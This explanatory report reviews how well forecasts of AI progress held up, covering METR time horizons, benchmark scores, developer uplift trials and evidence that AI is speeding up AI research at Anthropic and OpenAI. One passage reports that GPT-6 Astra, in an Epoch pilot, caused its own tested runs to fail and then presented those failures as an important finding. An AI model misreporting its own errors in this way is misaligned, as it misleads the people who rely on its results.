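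The group's forecast of time horizons was more accurate. In 2025, the 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in its original graph, which contained an error. In that central run, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. This is almost certainly too high, because METR's latest estimate of the 50% horizon is about one week, and the 80% horizon is always shorter.

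The AI Digest survey asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress in 2025. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%. Some respondents argued that the benchmark's tasks suited reasoning models, that companies were optimising for it, and that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores start to climb. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and is puzzled that the score wasn't closer to 90%. A dozen forecasters on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* expected 89.3%.

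The AI Digest forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Their forecasts were too low for Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity contests. Some expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test, and others said the tasks looked hard.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new survey, which closed in late January. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, ran matching questions. In March, the median forecast on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* was between 3.5 and 4 months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks. In April, the median forecast on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* was between 170 and 175.

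In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. At the start of February, traders on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* gave a 53% chance of a horizon above 20 hours and a 14% chance of one above 40.

| Forecast | Expected | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
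| AI Digest: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Metaculus: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 89.3% | 80.9% | Too high |
| AI Digest: RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| AI Digest: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| AI Digest: Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| AI Digest: OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
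| Khoja: over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by August 2026 | 85% chance | 96.2% by November | Probably right |
| Cotra, January: 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours in November | Too low |
| Manifold, February: 50% horizon, end of 2026 | Just over 20 hours | About 40 hours in November | Too low |
| Cotra, March: 50% horizon, end of 2026 | Over 100 hours | About 40 hours in November | Too high so far |
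| *AI 2027* model: 80% horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 working weeks | Under a week in November | Too high so far |
| AI Digest 2026 question, Manifold odds: horizon doubling time | 3.5 to 4 months | About 3.6 months | Almost none so far |
| AI Digest 2026 question, Manifold odds: highest ECI score | 170 to 175 | Due on 31 December | |

### The jump that Greenblatt expected

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought AI might improve very quickly at programming tasks that are easy to check, because companies were about to do far more reinforcement learning. It seemed possible to him that a model would have a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

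In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that the extra reinforcement learning had not produced any very large jumps. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024, but o3 may have caused a one-time bump before the old pace returned. Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days from then on, and lowered the estimated chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

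Part of the shortfall came from METR's tasks. When METR revised them in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose to more than three and a half hours. That was still less than half of what Greenblatt had thought possible, and no model's estimate passed eight hours until Claude Opus 4.6's did in February, about six months late.

The predicted rate of one doubling every 170 days was too slow. Starting from GPT-5's revised time horizon, it gives a horizon of about 23 hours for November 2026, when METR's estimate was about 40 hours. Greenblatt had revised the forecast long before then. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both performed well above expectations, and Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. By March, Redwood Research had published Greenblatt's new estimate, perhaps a 26% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, which was almost the same as at the start of 2025.

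### Cotra's 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 AI Digest survey, forecast on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, and horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, the longest would reach just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast more than that because recent growth might be faster.

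Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 14.5 hours and later corrected this to about 12. Cotra didn't take the number literally, because the test had so few long tasks, but found the individual results hard to dismiss. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. On 5 March, Cotra called the January forecast "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

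Cotra also wondered whether horizons would mean much at that length. A team can divide a month-long project into pieces in a way it can't divide a single bug fix. If AIs could do 80-hour tasks consistently and some of them managed the others, they might handle projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

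So far, the January forecast has been closer than the one that replaced it. The January forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7, while the revised forecast of 100 hours is two and a half times METR's November estimate. The comparison is rough because that estimate comes from a new set of tasks. Still, Cotra may well have been right to raise the forecast and yet have raised it too far.

### Did progress speed up in 2026?

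Forecasts for 2025 were too high for SWE-bench Verified but too low for Cybench and OSWorld. In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed Cotra's predictions about tasks outside programming and found that AI was meeting them 30% to 50% sooner than expected. AI was far ahead of schedule in mathematics and roughly on schedule in planning events. Cotra had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which probably favoured AI.

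The jump Greenblatt predicted may also have happened on work that METR's tasks didn't capture. He expected it on work that is easy to check, and by March 2026 he thought horizons on the easiest work to check were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks.

How fast coding benchmarks rose in 2025 depends heavily on which year o3 is assigned to. OpenAI announced the model in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose only 9 points in 2025 if o3's score counts toward 2024, but 26 points if it counts toward 2025. Greenblatt used public release dates to calculate growth rates for time horizons, so o3 made 2025 look fast on that measure but slow on SWE-bench Verified when its score was counted in 2024.

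Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had more than twice the horizon of a model released ten weeks earlier. If growth had continued at that rate, horizons would have passed 100 hours in August. But OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and Akimov records its horizon as 6.5 hours, slightly below its predecessor's. Anyone who looked only at OpenAI's models would have thought progress had stalled.

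Saturation makes percentage scores hard to compare between years. Between o3's announcement and the end of 2025, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the best model failed fell by about a third, from 28% to 19%. Over the next year it fell by four-fifths, to under 4%. Leaked answers could account for some of this apparent acceleration. Saturation doesn't explain why the 2025 forecasts were too high, because later models scored well above 88%.

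Other measures suggest that progress sped up earlier. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Greenblatt later estimated that time horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025, and METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

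The January forecasts for 2026 were probably too low mostly because forecasters gave too much weight to the years before 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had both assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, but cut it to 4 and 4.5 months in early 2026, according to AI Futures Project. If the time horizon had doubled every 3.5 months from METR's original estimate for Opus 4.5, it would have reached about 52 hours by November 2026. Cotra's January forecast implied about 20 hours by then, so the recent trend was more accurate, although somewhat too fast.

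## Do benchmark gains carry over to everyday software work?

Benchmark gains partly carry over to everyday software work. In early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers slower on their own projects, even though the underlying models did well on benchmarks. By 2026, the tools were probably speeding most programmers up. But every speed-up METR has measured in its trials is below 2x, and AI's unsupervised work often isn't good enough to use without changes.

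Most benchmarks measure what an AI can do alone on a prepared task. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that comparing AI systems with each other often fails to show how they affect the people who use them. Researchers can measure that effect directly in an uplift trial, where they choose at random who works with AI or which tasks people may use it for. Because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, a difference too large to be chance must come from the AI.

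### The slowdown of early 2025

METR ran its first trial of this kind between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers from major open-source projects chose tasks from their own to-do lists, breaking up large ones into pieces that would take an hour or two. For each of the 246 tasks, the developer predicted how long it would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly allowed or barred AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

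The developers expected AI to cut their times by 24%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). After the trial, the developers still thought AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

These developers knew their projects very well, which probably explains part of the result. A developer who already knows which lines to change gains little from a tool, because they have to explain the problem to it and then read what it writes. Someone new to the code might have gained much more.

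The models are long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is not evidence about AI in late 2026. It is more interesting as a contrast with benchmark results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly matched the experts' eight-hour median on RE-Bench, yet tools built on models of that generation slowed these developers down on tasks that took an hour or two.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on 143 code repositories and submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR again randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The table shows how working time changed when AI was allowed, with negative numbers meaning time saved.

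| Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Taken at face value, the first two rows mean that developers worked about 1.45 times as fast with the newer tools as with the older ones. METR's time horizons roughly quadrupled over those months, so a large benchmark gain would have come with a much smaller gain in real work. But six of the original developers didn't return for the second trial, and both of its intervals include zero effect.

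METR doesn't trust these estimates. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so those with the highest opinion of it tended to stay out of the trial. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

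Holding back even one task can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Together they take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, so AI nearly doubles the developer's speed. If the developer keeps the big task out of the trial, the trial will show no speed-up. Becker and colleagues point out that these choices seem to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but a minority of tasks can account for most of the time saved.

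Agents also make time hard to record, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs. For example, a developer might give three agents one two-hour task each, supervise them all at once, and finish everything in three hours. If each task were timed separately, it would appear to take three hours instead of two, a 50% slowdown, even though the developer did six hours of work in three.

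Some developers didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the tasks that turn out to be slow without AI, the times for the tasks they finish make unaided work look faster than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI.

Most of these problems lower the estimate, so the true speed-up was probably larger than 4% or 18%, but it's unclear by how much. Becker and colleagues call their data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025, and they based their belief that developers had become faster partly on conversations with those developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), from the same winter, goes further and says the new data suggest that recent models "cause material acceleration". It is probably right that these models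 speed developers up, but the trial alone can't establish this.

### Two models on the same task

One way around these problems is to give every developer the same task, so that nobody can hold back the tasks AI is best at. METR also considered having each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from choosing between tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would sign up if they might have to go without AI for the whole trial.

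METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, so it was about 1.8 times as fast.

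The 1.8x speedup is for Fable 5 relative to Opus 4.6, not relative to working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.3 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 2.3 times as fast as they would be without AI. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, the total would be 1.8x. A series of such trials could track progress long after programmers all refuse to work without AI, but someone would have to compare the first model in the series with no AI.

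A speed-up calculated this way also depends on how quickly people's progress tails off, so a slightly better model can look much faster when most of the gains come early. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group had cut the script's running time by 50% after 4.4 hours and by 52% after eight. A model that got people to 52% by 4.4 hours would count as 1.8 times as fast, though it would be only two percentage points ahead at that point.

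The task was also easy to check, since participants could time the script. The 1.8x gain is therefore good evidence that newer models help people more on this kind of work. The gain would probably be smaller on a vague feature request.

### Output per engineer at OpenAI

Epoch AI tried to measure how much engineers produce rather than how long they take. It studied the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to mid-June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. Three language models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken one experienced engineer who knew the code and had no AI tools. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, divided the hours evenly among the days people had worked on the change, and added up each person's hours for each day.

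If a day's total is more than 24 hours, the contributor produced more than anyone could have written by hand in a day. The table shows how often that happened, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Quarter | Working days in the data | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% (10.0–21.6) | 2.0% (0.7–5.8) |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% (5.3–9.5) | 0.7% (0.3–1.8) |
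| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% (5.7–9.2) | 1.0% (0.5–2.0) |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% (16.0–20.1) | 5.1% (4.1–6.5) |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% (22.7–27.7) | 8.2% (6.8–9.9) |

Epoch AI's headline comparison is between the first and last rows, but 2.0% of 101 days is only two days. The clearer change came around the turn of the year, when the share of days above 24 hours rose from 1.0% to 5.1% in a single quarter. The intervals understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if every day were independent, even though the same 41 people account for all of them.

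The upward trend is more trustworthy than the estimated hours themselves. The three models agreed closely on which changes were bigger, but for a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate is twice the true figure, a "24-hour" day contains 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer could do without AI. A constant error would leave the upward trend in place, but one that grew over time would distort it. The error could grow because agents tend to write longer code than people do, so as they write more of a project, the same improvement may look like more work. Epoch AI told the models to judge by difficulty rather than length, but had no measured human times to check their estimates against.

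The method comes from Amy Deng of METR, who applied it to 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff. In METR's checks, the models' estimates were within a factor of two or three of human estimates. Those models had access to whole transcripts, whereas Epoch AI's had only a description and a sample of each change, so we can't judge the accuracy of Epoch AI's estimates from METR's checks.

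Even perfect estimates would give only an upper bound on the time saved. Without AI, the contributors would have built something simpler or left it out rather than spend 30 hours writing the same code by hand. There is also no comparison group, and a growing team or a new phase of the project could have changed the numbers.

### Why AI feels faster than it measures

In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had cut their task times by 20%, but their times had risen by 19%. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 divided by 0.80). If that factor still held, an engineer who feels twice as fast would be about 1.3 times as fast. Nobody has shown that it still holds, and it may not, because agents have changed the work so much.

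People rarely do the same task twice, so they have to guess how long it would have taken without the model. Waiting for a model and reading its output may also feel less like work than writing code by hand. People probably remember impressive successes more easily than an afternoon lost to a subtle mistake.

Another reason is that people may answer with their speedup on the tasks where they use AI most. If AI makes an engineer five times as fast at work that used to take half the week, and doesn't speed up the rest, the whole week's work takes 60% as long as before. The engineer is about 1.7 times as fast overall but may well remember the fivefold gain.

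AI also changes which tasks people do. Suppose an engineer uses it to build a dashboard in two hours that would have taken 20 by hand. Without AI, the engineer would never have built the dashboard, and might have judged it worth only three hours of effort. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and about value, meaning what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The dashboard's speed gain is 10x, but its value gain is only 1.5x, because two hours of work produced something worth three. An employer deciding how many engineers to hire should care about the value gain.

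Part of the gap, however, comes from the trials rather than people's judgement. Developers in the second trial held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so someone who reports a large speed-up on those tasks could be right even though the trial found almost none.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Speed matters less if somebody else has to redo the work. METR found that maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

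At that rejection rate, only half the changes from a model with a perfect benchmark score would be ready to use. For Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9%, the share would be about 40%. METR published the finding in March 2026, so it doesn't cover models from later in the year, which may write cleaner code. A rejected change may also still be useful. Human programmers revise their work after reviewers comment on it, but models can't do this on SWE-bench.

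Epoch AI has compared models with its own employees on a wider range of work. In October 2026, it gave six leading models 11 realistic tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

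In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected such work from an employee or sent it back. The unmet requirements may also be the hardest ones.

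The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Such mistakes can occur even when a program runs without errors, so they would worry a company whose engineers had stopped checking.

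In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a further test, run in November on six models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees.

Epoch's standard is demanding, and its choice of tasks makes the models look slightly worse than they are. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. AI will always fail a test that drops each task once AI can do it. Most of the tasks also weren't software engineering, so an AI could fail many of them and still replace a company's programmers.

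An AI can also fail this test and still save people a lot of time. If a task takes an employee ten hours, and checking and repairing the AI's version takes five, the AI has doubled the employee's speed even though it can't replace them.

### Could a trial detect an automated coder?

A person stays in charge in all of METR's trials, whereas an automated coder would have to be able to work without one. A speed-up of 1.8x is far below the roughly 20x that Kokotajlo associates with an automated coder, but speed-ups need not grow steadily. The last few tasks that need a person can keep the measured speed-up low until shortly before an AI can do the whole job.

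A more direct trial would compare engineers using an AI with the same AI working alone. If the engineers made no difference to the results, the AI could probably replace them on those tasks. The tasks would have to be a random sample of the company's real work, including vague requests.

Such a trial would also need to last much longer than eight hours to measure the problems that badly designed code causes later. None of these studies followed a project for long enough.

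## How far do AI coders already speed up the building of better AI?

METR's trials of programmers outside AI companies found speed-ups of less than 2x. AI companies give their own staff unreleased models and far more computing power, and use both to build the next models. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where central estimates imply that AI makes models improve about 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as they would without it. This is much less than the speed-up Anthropic's staff report in their own work, and most of the evidence isn't public.

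### The outer loop

Reinforcement learning improves a model during its own training. In a slower loop, each model also helps build its successor. A company's current model writes much of the code that trains the next one, helps create the environments it will practise in, and runs many of the experiments that show which changes work. If the next model is better at these jobs, the one after it may arrive sooner.

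Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and internal systems, according to Tom's Hardware. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed about eight times as many lines per day as before, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and the Mythos preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's actual training didn't speed up 52-fold, presumably because engineers had already optimised most of its code.

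People still make the main decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) groups the text produced by its researchers' agents into types of work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output.

### Why a tenfold gain in coding is a small gain in research

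Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and AI makes that half ten times as fast. Ten hours of work would take 5.5 hours, so they would work about 1.8 times as fast overall.

They also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

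*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, from people or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for research. If *C* stays the same, making labour 1.8 times as fast makes software progress 1.4 times as fast.

Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. If better software accounts for half of overall progress, and the other half continues at its old pace, the tenfold gain in coding makes overall progress (1.4 + 1)/2 = 1.2 times as fast. The table applies the same steps to larger gains in labour.

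| Speed-up of all research labour | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.6x |
| 10x | 3.5x | 2.3x |
| 30x | 6.5x | 3.7x |

The exponents are rough assumptions. The formula may also overestimate the speedup, because it lets extra labour make up for scarce computing power without limit. If half of a project's schedule is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, speeding up everything else can at most double the project's pace.

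OpenAI inadvertently produced some evidence that computing power is scarce. In August, new security rules restricted experiments with its Astra model, and the computing power going to that class of model fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to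 Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

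When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the trend for Anthropic alone could be the better guide. The choice matters because the estimated increase is 90% for Anthropic alone but 40% for all developers.

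The recent gain could reflect a one-time jump, faster growth, or both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that with only the public models, one could argue that scores jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise rose at their old pace. Including unreleased models makes this much harder to argue and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. A jump could come from a single large model, whereas faster growth suggests that Anthropic can now make improvements more quickly. The graph has too few unreleased models to show how much of the gain came from each.

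According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since a description of what sped up Anthropic's research might well help a competitor. But outsiders have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

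Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

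### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica, it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is less than half. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, which also speeds up progress. Experiment compute is separate from the compute used to train the finished model, so METR's point about training compute doesn't rule out this effect.

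A rough calculation shows how the share could fall below half. If a company increases labour and research compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting gain (on a logarithmic scale) under Greenblatt's exponents. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%. But if the company bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could reasonably credit AI with that part too. METR and Tadepalli may therefore disagree partly about what "due to AI" means. Separating labour from compute matters for forecasting because a company can start more agents more easily than it can increase its computing power.

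With a share of 50%, AI speeds up progress by a factor of at most 1.45. If the overall acceleration is only 1.4, the limit is about 1.3 for a share of 80% and 1.2 for a share of 50%.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the bottleneck calculation in reverse to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. For overall progress to double through better software alone, software progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is 10x, as though the researchers did ten days of work each day.

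Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12x. That fits Cotra's estimate, but programmers have overestimated such speed-ups before. Earlier in the year, Greenblatt thought a much smaller claim, that Mythos had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive, was very unlikely to be literally true. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim means employees would find AI as useful as being able to do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

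Cotra's calculation is also very sensitive to its starting point, because it squares the software speed-up. If AI makes overall progress only 1.2 times as fast, the lowest figure above, and software accounts for half of progress, then software progress is 1.4 times as fast and labour needs to be only about twice as fast. If overall progress is 1.7 times as fast, labour needs to be almost 6 times as fast, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. The public evidence therefore fits anything from Kokotajlo's August estimate of 2x for engineers at the leading company to Cotra's 10x for researchers.

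Even so, the acceleration was larger than some well-informed people expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether a shortage of compute for experiments is one of them.

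### What OpenAI measured

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

According to the same announcement, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. Before June, agents had worked less in total than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that some researchers spent up to $23,000.

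These figures measure how much OpenAI uses agents, not how much the agents achieve. An agent that runs for eight hours could do a week of a person's work or waste the whole time on a mistake. The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company gained much more computing power over the same period, which would probably have raised the number even without agents.

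There were some signs that AI was saving people time. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than these numbers, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of people's time.

OpenAI published a second report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). It includes a more direct measure, the share of delegated tasks that agents finish without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share was 46%, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI says in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) that the result could lead to faster AI development.

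OpenAI's definition of an "intern" requires only that the system can do some tasks lasting days, when they are well defined and a person is directing it. The system can therefore qualify even though it fails at more than half of these shorter tasks. In the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

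Success also depended heavily on the type of task. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference code, which runs a model after training. Watching a training run is often routine, while a change to inference code has to keep a large, heavily optimised system fast and correct. This difference is a reason not to assume that an AI company can automate all of its programming before the rest of its research.

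Anthropic reports much better figures, with Claude succeeding at 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Each company chose its own tasks and defined success itself, so this comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's models are three times as good.

### Are the benchmark trends misleading?

Ramez Naam thinks that data from inside the companies should replace extrapolations from benchmarks. Naam starts with an estimate, based on ECI scores, that the best models had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which are only about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios are 33 and 41 if each company's figure is compared with the benchmark estimate for the same model instead of the best one. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, by factors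 of 111 and 114.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If so, the gap is widening, and a constant correction to the forecasts won't fix it.

One objection to the ratio of 133 is that ECI is a poor way to estimate time horizons. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos in May. Doubling every 3.6 months, that would have reached about 6.5 hours by September, about a quarter of the 26.7 hours in Naam's comparison. The objection is strong, but 6.5 hours is still more than 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

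Critics also point out that some of the tasks people delegate may be impossible, for instance because the instructions are wrong or the agent lacks access to a file. This can greatly reduce an 80% horizon. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a METR-style success curve with a typical steepness (β = 0.6), this roughly halves the horizon. If 15% are impossible, the horizon falls to a fifth of its original length. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length.

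Impossible tasks matter much less at a 50% success rate, but the gap between the results on OpenAI's tasks and METR's is still large. An agent that completes 46% of OpenAI's tasks lasting two to four hours has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about 40 hours for the best models on METR's tasks. Even if a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, correcting for this would raise OpenAI's figure by less than a factor of two.

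Some of the remaining gap may come from how task length is measured. METR times people who are often new to the code. OpenAI has an AI estimate how long a person would need, and if the estimate assumes someone who knows the code, the same job will count as a much shorter task. Instructions may also differ. METR's tasks come with complete ones, while researchers may give an agent a vague instruction because they expect to correct it later. The agent then fails to finish unaided, even though the researcher may be happy with the result.

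The choice of tasks can bias agents' measured success rates in either direction. Researchers probably don't delegate work they think agents can't do, which raises the rate. As agents improve, people give them harder work, which lowers the rate and hides some of the progress.

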